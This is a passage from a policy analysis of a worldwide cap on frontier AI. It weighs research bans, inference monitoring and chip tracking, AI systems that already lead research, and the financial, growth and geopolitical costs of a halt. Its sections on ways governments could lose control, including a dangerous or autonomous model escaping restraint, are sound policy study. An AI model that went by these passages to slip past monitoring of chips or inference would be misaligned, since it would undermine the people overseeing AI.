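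The case for restricting research despite these drawbacks depends on how long the limits have to last. Barnett thinks some restrictions on research would probably be necessary for any restraint longer than a few months. At g = 3, governments could instead lower the ceiling for a year or two and accept that the cap would weaken somewhat. At g = 16 or more, they would soon have to supervise very small clusters. At any of the rates in the table, a halt lasting decades would need a research ban.

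### When AI does the research

Interviews and employment records can help enforce research restrictions only if research needs people. Once models can do the research themselves, a secret project needs only chips. Scher notes that AI systems are easier to copy and harder to find than human researchers, although monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

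This threatens a central premise of the halt, that existing models are safe to keep running. Scher and colleagues defended that premise by saying that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing superintelligence merely by running.

For the strongest models, that judgement is out of date. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate is rough because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Code from OpenAI also suggests that AI is helping. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very demanding code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

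In *The Closing Window*, Barnett counts a model as "catastrophically dangerous" if it can substantially help develop a directly harmful one, but treats existing systems as safe to run. A model that leads a quarter of a top company's research is hard to exclude from that definition.

It might still achieve little under a halt, because it would have few chips on which to test its ideas. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI systems that can fully automate AI development could produce dramatically better ones within months, even with fixed computing power. Ho thinks this is less likely, since a shortage of computing power for training would probably hold back progress. Both arguments concern companies that are free to train new models, and a halt would allow far fewer experiments. The danger of running today's models is therefore uncertain,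 but governments can no longer assume it is negligible.

A halt that began now would probably need controls on inference, which an earlier halt could have avoided. Governments could approve only weaker models, or require software to scan users' requests and the models' answers for AI research. Either rule would intrude on the everyday use that the halt was supposed to leave alone. Plan S would roughly double the amount of AI available to use, so there would be more use to control.

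Neither rule would cover unmonitored chips. The weights of the largest downloadable models take up about 1,000 gigabytes, according to Barnett. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so someone could legally run a downloaded copy on them without supervision. Claude's weights are not public, so this gap becomes serious when downloadable models can do comparable research.

### Which losses governments could reverse

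Barnett describes 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates, based on his own judgement, how hard each would be to undo.

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Chip owners defeat monitoring; AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; threats of enforcement lack credibility |
| Difficult to reverse | Existing chips or new production escape tracking; distributed training improves; research restrictions fail; society comes to depend on AI; geopolitical changes make agreement harder |
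| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithms keep improving; new kinds of AI or longer inference undermine training limits; someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model, releases one, or releases a model that can operate on its own |

Nobody can make researchers around the world forget a published method, whereas a state that refuses inspections can later agree to them. A dangerous model is also hard to take back. Ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, and even an owner who deleted them all could not prove it to a rival.

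Better algorithms need not end a cap at once, because governments can lower the ceiling and supervise smaller clusters until ordinary computers are enough to build a dangerous model. But if algorithms improve by a factor of 10 a year, which is Ho's best guess, each year of delay before a cap begins would cut the computation needed for such a model to a tenth, and no later agreement could reverse that. Barnett concedes that nobody knows where the point of no return lies. He recommends that governments start tracking chips and AI abilities now. He expects this to cost relatively little, and it would leave the decision about a cap open.

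## What a cap would do to investment, chipmakers and lenders

Delay also makes a cap more expensive for investors, because companies add to their data centres every year. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a paper for the Brookings Institution, estimates that an AI data-centre campus costs about $41 billion per gigawatt of power capacity. About two-thirds of that pays for chips and other computing equipment, and the rest pays for buildings and power supply. The paper projects US investment of about $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, or roughly $1.3 trillion a year, which averages 3.6% of GDP. In an earlier draft, Van Nieuwerburgh put the American railway boom of 1865–1890 at 2.4% of GDP and the telecoms boom of 1996–2003 at 0.8%.

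The projection assumes that developers will finish a very large number of planned projects. Hunchfox (2026), in *The Cost of Abundance*, forecasts only $3.8 trillion of AI capital spending between 2023 and 2030. Hunchfox cites a market study that found 43.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity running in the Americas, 25.3 under construction and 191.3 in earlier stages of planning. Many planned projects may never get power or customers.

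Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, known as hyperscalers, raised their combined capital spending from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh expects it to pass $800 billion in 2026 and, for the first time, to exceed the cash their businesses generate.

### Who has lent the money

The hyperscalers increasingly borrow to cover the difference. Georgieva (2026), who heads the International Monetary Fund (IMF), writes in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* that their share of new investment-grade bonds rose from under 1% to 10% in two years.

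Other companies borrow on the hyperscalers' behalf. Typically, a developer raises the money, builds a data centre and leases it to a hyperscaler. Some of the money is private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks. Some is securitised debt, meaning bonds backed by bundled claims on future rent. According to Chicago Booth, the lenders include insurers, pension funds and funds aimed at small investors. PIMCO, an investment manager, counts $822 billion of future lease payments that the hyperscalers have promised but do not yet show on their balance sheets, up from $675 billion at the end of February 2026.

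Van Nieuwerburgh describes Meta's Hyperion project as a two-gigawatt campus costing about $30 billion. Meta sold 80% of it to the investment firm Blue Owl, and their joint venture borrowed $27 billion. If the campus lost 30% of its value, it would be worth $21 billion, or $6 billion less than the debt.

Meta has agreed to rent the campus on a series of four-year leases starting in 2029, and it can leave at each renewal. If it leaves and the property sells for less than a guaranteed minimum, Meta must pay the difference. The lenders therefore rely on Meta at least as much as on the buildings. A cap could trigger many such guarantees at once, because tenants would leave at the same time and few buyers would want the buildings. Meta could probably pay, but lenders to smaller cloud companies have less protection. Bonds issued by one of these companies, CoreWeave, fell in October 2026 when investors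 worried about borrowing costs and AI profits, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026).

### The damage depends on what the cap stops

A ban on large training runs would leave existing chips in use, but it could interrupt orders for new ones. The company in Larsen and Dean's example would get 2.7 times as much capacity for customers by moving chips out of research, without buying any. If customers' needs doubled every nine months, in line with the industry's recent growth, the company could go about 13 months without ordering a chip. Orders might then recover, unless customers lost interest in models that no longer improved much.

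The hyperscalers might do fairly well under such a ban. In *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026), D.A. Davidson analyst Gil Luria predicted that if progress slowed, they would stop building and collect the returns on what they already own. Amazon's cash flow surged after it similarly cut back warehouse construction following the pandemic. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have more to lose because their valuations depend on better models, although they would also save on research.

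A limit on chip production would make existing chips scarcer, so their owners could charge more and loans secured on them would become safer. Chipmakers would sell fewer chips at higher prices, and the makers of chip-factory equipment would lose orders for new plants. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that a hardware shortage could raise the value of existing data centres while causing losses for lenders to projects whose chips never arrived.

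Switching chips off would do the most financial damage, because their owners would have no income from them but would still have to repay their loans. The chips would also keep ageing, so a two-year shutdown could use up much of their commercial life even if it did not damage them. Courts would probably have to decide whether tenants still owed rent on buildings they were legally barred from using. If governments compensated the owners, taxpayers would bear much of the loss instead of lenders.

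### Cancelled orders and idle sites

A cap would hurt chipmakers early, because they commit to buying memory and factory capacity before they sell the finished chips. American export controls have already caused a small loss of this kind. After the April 2025 licence rule for its H20 chip, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and for supplies it had promised to buy. It also said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20 chips that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the next quarter. AMD took a charge of about $800 million over its own chip for China.

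Nvidia's total revenue still grew, reaching $215.9 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2026. Customers elsewhere wanted more of its other chips than it could make. Under a worldwide cap there would be no such customers, so the H20 losses are a poor guide to how much damage a cap would do. They are more useful for judging how quickly the damage would come, since Nvidia recorded the charge within weeks of the new rule.

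Construction could stop almost as quickly. By Van Nieuwerburgh's estimates, buildings and power supply cost about $13 billion per gigawatt. If all 25.3 gigawatts under construction in the Americas were AI campuses, their buildings and power supply would cost roughly $330 billion, some of which developers have already spent.

New York began a small test in July 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul paused state environmental permits for new hyperscale data centres for up to a year while officials wrote rules to protect residents' electricity bills and the environment, according to WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the affected projects at $10 billion, less than 1% of what Van Nieuwerburgh expects the United States to invest in an average year. Business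 groups warned that the pause could hurt the state (Hughes and Chayes, 2026, *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*). But developers can build in another state, so investment that New York loses may go to a state such as Ohio. Under a national cap, other states could not make up the loss in this way.

### What share prices suggest

Investors had to consider a slowdown seriously for the first time in September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI backed slower development of frontier models over a weekend. On Monday 14 September, Nvidia's shares fell 3.4%, cutting its market value by $176.6 billion (郑, 2026, *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元*). AMD fell 4.4%, ASML 7.25% and Soitec, a French supplier of materials for chips, 12.6%. Roytburg reports that Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose between 1.4% and 2% that morning.

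The split fits Luria's argument that a slowdown would hurt the companies selling equipment more than those buying it. Investors had other worries that day, including oil above $108 a barrel, a ten-year US Treasury yield of 5% and a likely rise in interest rates. These could explain part of the general decline, but they don't obviously explain why chipmakers fell while their largest customers rose. The loss was well under half the $441.5 billion that Nvidia had gained on 27 August after issuing a strong revenue forecast.

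The drop does not measure what an actual cap would cost, because investors thought one was unlikely. Hsiao (2026) reports in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that President Trump had already rejected a slowdown. If a cap would halve Nvidia's value, a 3.4% fall caused entirely by fear of a cap would mean that investors had raised their estimate of its probability by only about seven percentage points.

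Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026) attempts a direct estimate. It models a two-year international pause from 2028 that cuts spending on training by 90%. In this scenario, the S&P 500 index of large American companies immediately falls 27.8% and is still down 17.6% a year later.

| Group of companies | Immediate change | Change after one year |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | −69% | −64% |
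| Chipmakers | −56% | −50% |
| Hyperscalers | −34% | −24% |
| Companies outside AI | −12% | −1% |

The length of the pause makes little difference in this model. A one-year pause cuts the index by 27.5% and a four-year pause by 29.6%, because investors expect lasting regulation afterwards. The economic importance of AI and the need for new training runs matter more. Varying both together gives falls of 19% to 36%.

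These are one investor's estimates, and they rest on extreme assumptions. The model assumes that without a pause, US economic growth would rise to 30% a year by 2040, so a pause destroys enormous expected profits. The implied loss for the AI sector is $840 trillion, more than eleven times the model's pre-pause value for the whole index. The ranking of the sectors is more believable than the totals, but it also calls for caution. The hyperscalers lose a third of their value in the model, whereas shares in three of the five rose when a slowdown became slightly more likely in September.

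### How much demand could disappear

The direct effect on the US economy is easier to limit. If the whole build-out stopped in a year of average spending, businesses would invest 3.6% of GDP less than Van Nieuwerburgh projects. American producers would lose less than that, because foreign factories make much of the equipment. If s is the share of the build-out that stops and m is the imported share of the equipment, then:

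**direct loss = 3.6% of GDP × s × [1/3 + 2/3 × (1 − m)]**

| Share of build-out that stops | No equipment imported | Half imported | All imported |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.6% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Half | 1.8% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| A quarter | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The 1.2% in the top row covers only the third of the spending that goes on buildings and power, which American firms mostly supply. The true figure for a complete stop is probably somewhat higher, because chips imported from Asia also support American output. Nvidia designs them in California and earns a large profit on each one. Every figure in the table would be higher in a year of above-average spending.

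The loss would also be much smaller if investment levelled off rather than collapsed, because flat investment would remove only what each year's increase now adds to growth. The Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* estimates that AI investment and the consumer spending encouraged by rising AI share prices together add over one percentage point to US growth.

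The table leaves out consumer spending, which could be a large omission. Bivens, in *AI briefing*, argues that rising share prices have so far supported the economy more than AI investment has. In Bayesian Investor's model, shareholders immediately lose $20 trillion. If households cut their spending by three cents for each dollar lost, a common rule of thumb, demand would fall by $600 billion, or about 1.7% of GDP. The real effect would be smaller if shares recovered quickly, and foreigners would bear part of the loss.

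The table also assumes that lenders keep lending. Georgieva warns that a severe fall in share prices could cascade through AI companies, which have large debts and buy from, invest in and lend to one another. Investors abroad own many of the same assets. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, judge the risks to financial stability to be moderate, and Bivens also saw little sign of fragile financing. Those assessments concern a boom that might disappoint investors. A sudden cap would hit every project at once, so lenders could not count on profits at one site to offset losses at another.

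But money and workers would eventually move to other uses. A commenter on *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* points out that investment leaving one industry goes to the next-best one, although factories and skills take longer to adjust than share portfolios. Electricians and transformers that data centres no longer needed could go to housing or the power grid. The Federal Reserve could also cut interest rates, and Congress could send aid to households. High inflation would normally discourage both, but a collapse in AI investment would reduce pressure on prices and interest rates.

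The IMF has modelled a sudden end to the boom that includes several of these indirect effects. In its October 2026 scenario, disappointed investors withdraw from AI, and by 2028 output is 1.8% lower in the United States and 1.1% lower worldwide, according to 中财网's *IMF预警AI泡沫破裂风险 全球增长前景蒙上阴影* (2026). 凤凰网 reports that the scenario would cut global growth in 2028 by up to 1.3 percentage points, and that the IMF does not call it a forecast. The IMF's *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (2026) describes an earlier, milder version that cut global growth by 0.4%.

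A cap could turn out better or worse than the IMF's scenario. Under a ban on training alone, customers would still pay for existing models, whereas in the IMF's scenario investors discover that AI earns too little. Switching off chips would destroy revenue that partly survives in that scenario. Governments could also announce a cap in advance and phase it in, which would give lenders time to adjust but also let companies stockpile chips.

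### Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands

Countries that supply AI equipment could suffer more, relative to their size, than the United States. Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, reports that the United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net import demand for chips and other AI equipment. If those two governments agreed on a cap that stopped new orders, exporters would lose most of their market and might have had little say in the deal.

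South Korea's exports in September 2026 were over 80% higher than a year earlier, according to 凤凰网, which describes an export boom across Asia that hides weak consumer spending. Under a cap, SK Hynix and Samsung could move some production from high-bandwidth memory to ordinary memory for phones and computers, but the extra supply would push prices down. South Korea's exports could drop quickly after such a rapid increase.

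Taiwan has the most concentrated exposure, through TSMC. Most advanced processor dies go into products other than AI chips, so TSMC could keep many of its production lines busy, but it would have far less use for its specialised packaging plants.

The Netherlands is exposed mainly through ASML, which would lose more from a limit on chip production than from a ban on training that left demand for chips high. Its orders might stay low for years if chipmakers needed no new factories. Its shares fell twice as far as Nvidia's on 14 September. The wider Dutch economy is probably less exposed than Taiwan's or South Korea's because chip equipment makes up a smaller part of it.

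Other exporters would feel the effects too. The IMF also raised its growth forecasts for Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand because of AI hardware (Lawder 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*). All these countries would probably fare much better under Plan A, because it lets chip production keep growing.

### Would investors lose some of this money anyway?

Hunchfox thinks most AI capital spending through 2030 will probably be unprofitable. Some data centres would sell for far less than they cost, but their new owners would keep them running. The Economic Policy Institute also believes that AI shares are in a bubble and that investment will fall when it bursts. If they are right, a cap would bring forward losses that investors would have suffered anyway, and only the additional losses would be a cost of the cap.

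An earlier correction might even be smaller. At Van Nieuwerburgh's projected pace, each year of waiting adds about $1.3 trillion of investment, much of it financed with debt, so a crash in 2030 would involve far more data centres and loans than one in 2027. A cap would still have costs, however. In an ordinary crash, buyers can pick up cheap data centres and find new uses for them, as Hunchfox expects. A cap could forbid the most valuable uses, and shutting down the chips would leave the data centres with no computing to sell.

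The case for a bubble is also uncertain. Nvidia's shares jumped in August after it forecast that revenue would grow by about 70% in its 2028 financial year. *Bubble or Nothing*, a 2025 paper by Advait Arun, warned that AI companies would struggle to refinance their debts, but he now thinks that danger has receded, according to PREA, an association of property investors. Strong demand for chips still does not prove that the final users of AI will pay enough to cover the chips' cost, because much of the demand comes from companies spending investors' money.

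Rents for chips two or three years old would be better evidence. If those rents cover the chips' original cost and interest, the existing investment is sound and a cap would cause most of the losses that followed it. If they don't, many lenders are already heading for losses. Sale prices of finished data centres and hyperscalers' decisions to renew or abandon leases would also help to show whether the investment is sound.

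Governments would also need to know how much customers value new models over old ones, since a ban on training would affect only the new ones. Anthropic's sales in June 2026, when the US government made it withdraw its two best models for almost three weeks, could provide some evidence. If customers switched to its older models, a training ban might do limited damage to revenue, but the damage would be much greater if they left or stopped spending. Three weeks is too short, though, to show what customers would do if they expected no better model for years.

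## Longer-run economic costs and gains

A cap's long-run cost also depends on how much more valuable new models are than existing ones. Under a ban on large training runs, businesses could keep finding uses for today's models for years, but they would have to wait for anything that requires a more capable model. The investment slump would come early and eventually pass, but a delay in growth could leave the economy smaller for decades.

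At first, spreading existing models may matter more than developing better ones. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to serve it. A cap that moved chips from research to customers would ease that shortage and might raise output for a year or two. Most businesses adopt technology slowly because of "weak links", the steps in a job that the technology doesn't speed up. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* points out that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desktops than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. Weak links would hold back better models too, so waiting for those models would sacrifice less output.

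### How much growth is at stake

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, treats the economy as a collection of tasks. Its results depend on how many tasks AI can affect, how widely businesses use it, how much it improves each task, and whether it replaces workers or assists them. Compared with what it would be without AI, US GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher in the modest scenario, 8.3% higher in the substantial one and 32% higher in the extreme one, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and growth reaches 15% a year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Model Puts U.S. GDP at $44.4 Trillion in Extreme AI Scenario* (2026) puts 2030 GDP at $34.1 trillion in the modest scenario, about $10 trillion less than in the extreme one.

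Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. The scenarios differ little through 2027, so a halt that year would come before most of the disputed gains. It would roughly freeze the set of tasks AI can do, but AI use could keep spreading. The economy could then reach the extreme scenario only if today's strongest models can already do almost half of cognitive work, given enough time and engineering, and nobody knows whether they can.

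Hyperscalers' capital spending makes sense on its present scale only if the companies expect AI to become much more productive. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) calculate that productivity in the AI sector would have to rise about 2.7 times for the investment projected for 2027 to break even. That jump alone would add 5 percentage points to cumulative growth by 2030. They then allow a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years, and their highest scenario adds 58 points.

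Their model allows a rough estimate of how much growth a training cap would block. The cap would preserve much of the first jump, which existing models could deliver, but might prevent the later ones. It would therefore preserve up to 5 points of growth and put as many as 53 at risk. This split is imprecise because some of the 2027 spending is made in expectation of models that the cap would forbid. The estimate also assumes that the companies are right about their investments. If they are overbuilding, as Hunchfox believes, even the 5-point figure is too high.

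In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider GDP growth of 4–5% a year a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. They expect AI's abilities to explode but doubt that GDP will do the same. They suggest asking how much richer people will be in 15 years before choosing a growth rate. Income would double over that period with growth of only 4.7% a year, and would increase tenfold with growth of 16.6%.

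Moll and Imas think double-digit growth would require several things at once. AI would have to automate work quickly across the whole economy, and consumers would have to keep spending on what machines produce instead of on personal services or scarce goods such as land. Someone would need enough income to buy the extra output, and firms would have to invest to make it. AI-driven cyberattacks would have to destroy little of the value, and automated research would have to speed up technology enormously. Moll and Imas have bet that growth in US output per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that Gad Levanon expects growth of 3–4% a year through 2031 if there is no recession.

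The most dramatic results come from *GATE* (2025), an Epoch AI model that links investment in computing power to automation and automation to growth. Under its default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which the hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* found astonishing. The model also predicts that investment in computing power may exceed 10% of world GDP, which Epoch AI described as roughly a 50-fold increase. The Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, puts this year's actual worldwide spending on data centres at almost $1 trillion, less than 1% of world GDP.

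With 2027 only weeks away, the 23% figure looks unattainable. GATE is more useful for showing how growth could become explosive. If machines can replace workers, a shortage of workers no longer limits output, and more investment can keep producing more growth. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts forecasts of more than 30% growth a year with the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 2% to US GDP over a decade.

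### What a five-year delay would cost

Suppose an economy would grow by 2% a year without AI and by 3% with it. If the extra percentage point of growth starts now, total output over the next ten years is 11.81 times today's annual output. If it starts five years later, the total is 11.35 times today's annual output. The delay costs 46% of today's annual output, or 3.9% of the ten-year total. For the United States, with output of about $31.5 trillion in 2026, that is roughly $14.5 trillion. In the tenth year, output is 4.8% lower than without the delay, and the gap stays at 4.8% if growth is then the same in both cases.

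The calculation assumes that the cap blocks all growth from AI for five years, that growth then rises to the rate it would have had from the start without the cap, and that the economy never catches up. It ignores inflation and counts a dollar in year ten as much as a dollar today. The table shows the results for other growth rates.

| Growth with AI | Output lost over ten years, in years of today's output | Output in year ten |
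|---|---|---|
| 2.4% a year | 0.2 | 2% lower |
| 3% a year | 0.5 | 5% lower |
| 4.5% a year | 1.2 | 11% lower |
| 15% a year | 9.5 | 45% lower |

The lowest rate is close to Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario, and 4.5% is the middle of Moll and Imas's range. In the last row, growth immediately jumps to the rate that Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario reaches in 2030 and stays there for ten years, which they do not forecast. The same cap costs about fifty times more in the last row than in the first, so the growth estimate affects the cost far more than most details of the cap's design.

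Two changes to the assumptions would greatly reduce the loss from the delay. If existing models could supply half of the extra growth during the cap, the loss in the 3% case would fall from 0.46 to 0.23 years of output. If output returned to its original path as soon as the cap ended, the loss would be 0.16 years. But such a rapid recovery might require AI to improve very suddenly, which is the danger many supporters of a cap want to avoid.

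### The boom in *AI 2040*

Plan A restricts AI for a decade and still projects faster growth than any of these estimates. From the early 2030s its member countries let production of robots and computing power grow no more than fourfold a year. The main published figures are:

| Year | Computing power | Economy |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | About 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide | |
| 2032 | US limit of 5 billion H100-equivalents | US limit of 80 million robots |
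| 2033 | | US output grows by slightly over 80%, a rate that lasts until 2039 |
| 2034 | 60 billion H100-equivalents worldwide | |
| 2035 | | Dividend of about $1 million for each American |

In a footnote, the AI Futures Project estimates the rise in world output over the 2030s at roughly 200-fold, an average of about 70% a year. Moll and Imas's bet contradicts the project's path for 2033.

These numbers depend above all on how fast machines can build more machines. A technical note from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organisation, gives the basic relationship for an economy in which machines do the work:

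**growth = s × q − δ**

Here s is the share of output that goes into new machines, q is the yearly output from each dollar of machines, and δ is the share of machines that wears out each year. If each dollar of machines produces 50 cents of output a year, half of output goes into new machines, and a tenth of all machines wear out each year, the economy grows by 15% a year. To grow by 80% a year with the same investment and wear, it would need each dollar of machines to produce $1.80 a year. Coefficient Giving adds that land, energy or materials could run short and slow growth further.

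Electricity could run short. An H100-equivalent needs roughly one kilowatt today, so 60 billion would draw 60,000 gigawatts, more than 15 times the world's current average electricity supply. Even if chips became ten times as efficient by 2034, they would need more than the entire current supply. Chips could also run short. The stock in *AI 2040* roughly triples every year between 2029 and 2034, whereas Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that growth will slow from about 2.2-fold a year today to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of lithography machines. In *AI 2040*, robots presumably build the extra factories and power stations.

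The permits are the other main input. They cost on the order of $200,000 per robot in 2032, which means companies want many more robots than the limit allows. Governments could therefore make growth in the scenario faster or slower by issuing more or fewer permits.

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes Krier's objection to *AI 2040*'s assumptions of very fast diffusion and explosive growth. If he is right, Plan A's restricted boom would bring much less wealth, but Plan S's complete halt would also give up much less.

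### Who gets scarce computing power

A limit on chip production would make chips scarce once demand outgrew the supply. A simple model of demand gives the price:

**price with the limit ÷ price without it = (chips wanted at the old price ÷ chips available)^(1/ε)**

The elasticity ε is the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1%. If customers want twice as many chips as exist, the price doubles when ε is 1, rises by 41% when ε is 2, and quadruples when ε is 0.5, because customers then have few alternatives. The elasticity for AI computing under a cap is unknown.

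Owners of licensed chips, mainly the hyperscalers, would receive the extra money from higher prices. Governments could collect this money instead by auctioning permits, as *AI 2040* proposes for both chips and robots. Selling 80 million robot permits at $200,000 each would raise $16 trillion, about enough to pay 340 million Americans an early dividend of $45,000 each.

In an open market, scarce chips go to the highest bidder. Banks and software companies could probably outbid universities and public hospitals, and providers would have little reason to keep offering free chatbots. Many buyers besides the leading AI laboratories would be competing, since Epoch AI thinks those laboratories use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Governments could reserve chips for science and medicine, but officials would have to decide which projects qualify, and companies would have reason to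 relabel commercial work as research. Subsidies would let researchers compete for chips without a fixed quota, at a cost to taxpayers.

New firms would do better under a training ceiling than under a production quota. When the leaders can't train larger models, followers can catch up, and cheaper methods help them do so. Under a quota, a new firm might have to rent its chips from a rival. Inspection is a smaller obstacle, since Rodriguez and Cox estimate that it adds perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of a new data centre.

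Poorer countries could lose heavily from a quota. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment. If governments shared out permits according to existing holdings, countries with few chips would continue to have few, and their companies would have to buy computing power at prices bid up by richer customers. Auctions would have much the same result unless poorer countries received some of the revenue.

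They would fare better under a training ban. Their clinics and schools could keep using downloadable models, and the gap between their tools and the best available would stop widening. They would still miss whatever better models might have brought, such as new medicines or better crops. Plan A promises other countries a share of the wealth, but the United States and China would decide how generous that share is.

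### Jobs and electricity

Slower progress would give workers more time to change occupations. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in 2030, and cognitive wages are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI. Wages in other occupations, such as construction, are 34% higher. A cap that prevented this outcome would protect many office workers, but builders and electricians would forgo a large raise.

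The owners of capital would lose most from such a cap. In the extreme scenario, output rises by 32% while labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Workers as a group therefore receive 59.4% of what output would be without AI (0.45 × 1.32), almost the same as the 60% they would have received anyway. The extra income goes to capital. Unless governments taxed and redistributed it, delaying this kind of growth until after 2030 would cost workers as a group almost no income.

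That result holds only in the extreme scenario. In the modest one, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point, so a cap would prevent little displacement. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists a 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast in which AI replaces 7% of US jobs and complements 63%. A training cap also would not stop existing models from displacing workers, and could speed up displacement by shifting chips from research to serving customers.

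In the longer run, wages may depend on computing power. The economist Restrepo models a world in which AI can do all essential work. Growth then comes from adding computing power, and wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to replace a worker. In that world, a production quota would limit growth. A ban on training new models would matter much less, because existing models could already do the work.

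A cap would reduce electricity demand mainly if it led to fewer data centres. In November 2026, the International Energy Agency projected that data centres' electricity use would double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI accounting for about three-quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. Preventing all of AI's share of the increase would save around 375 terawatt-hours a year, a little over 1% of the world's current electricity use. The effect would be larger in places with many data centres, where the agency says projects already exceed what the grid can support.

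The saving could also be much bigger than the agency's projection implies. Europe 2031 expects 370 gigawatts of AI computing by 2031, which would use more than 3,000 terawatt-hours a year at full load. But a training ban would save little electricity at first, because chips that answer customers' questions also need power.

### Weighing delay against catastrophe

None of the growth estimates accounts for the risk of an AI catastrophe. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), an earlier paper by Charles Jones, who co-wrote the Anthropic scenarios, includes that risk. In its simplest model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of human extinction. Society chooses how many years to use AI and then stops permanently.

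In Jones's model, AI brings 10% annual growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction. Society should keep using it as long as another year's growth is worth more than the lives put at risk, which holds until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Jones starts this ratio at six. It rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them relative to staying alive. How fast it rises depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value. If each doubling of income is equally valuable (logarithmic utility), society should use AI for 40 years, which would raise consumption about 55-fold with a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls faster, in inverse proportion to the square of income, society should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%.

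Raising the annual risk from 1% to 2% is enough to reverse the answer. The ratio then falls to five, below the starting value of six, so society should never use the technology, even in the case where Jones's original numbers favour using it for 40 years.

The same values can be used to judge a cap, which delays AI rather than abandoning it. Suppose a person has 40 years to live, logarithmic utility and no preference for earlier years over later ones. Suppose also that AI would raise growth for all 40 years, that the growth lost to a five-year delay is never made up, and that the catastrophe would otherwise strike immediately. If AI would raise growth from 2% to 3%, the delay must cut the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile. The threshold is 1.7 points for growth of 4.5% and 6.4 points for growth of 15%. These thresholds would be somewhat higher if the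 catastrophe came later, because the person would have fewer years to lose.

Even the highest threshold is below the risk that many supporters of a cap expect, but a cap would have to remove that risk, not just postpone it. Faster growth may also come with greater danger, because an AI system that could raise growth to 15% would have to be much more powerful than one that adds a single percentage point. Someone who expects AI to add only modest growth would therefore expect to lose less from a delay, but may also see less danger to justify it.

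The strongest economic case against delay involves health. If about 1% of people die each year and advanced AI would halve that rate, a five-year delay would raise the average person's chance of dying by 2.5 percentage points. That is more than the threshold in the 3% and 4.5% growth cases. The argument assumes that AI would deliver these medical gains soon after it arrived, and that narrow medical models, which even the halt would allow, could not. Counting future generations favors delay, because they would still benefit from the same cures if these came a few years later, but would never exist if humanity went extinct.

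## Why governments would join, stay or leave

A five-year delay could benefit the world on balance and still look like a bad choice to a government that stops while its rival carries on. Whether a cap starts and how long it lasts therefore depend partly on what each government expects the other to do.

### The choice facing two rivals

Suppose the United States and China each choose between stopping the training of more capable models and racing to build them. The numbers below are illustrative and show one country's expected gain or loss compared with a world in which both stop. A country gains 10 if it wins the race and loses 10 if the other country wins. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, and the effort subtracts 1 from each country's result. Any race may also end in a catastrophe, in which case each country loses 100 and the other gains and losses no longer apply.

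| What happens | No risk of catastrophe | 5% risk | 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| This country races alone | +10 | +4.5 | −1 |
| Both race | −1 | −5.95 | −10.9 |
| Only the rival races | −10 | −14.5 | −19 |

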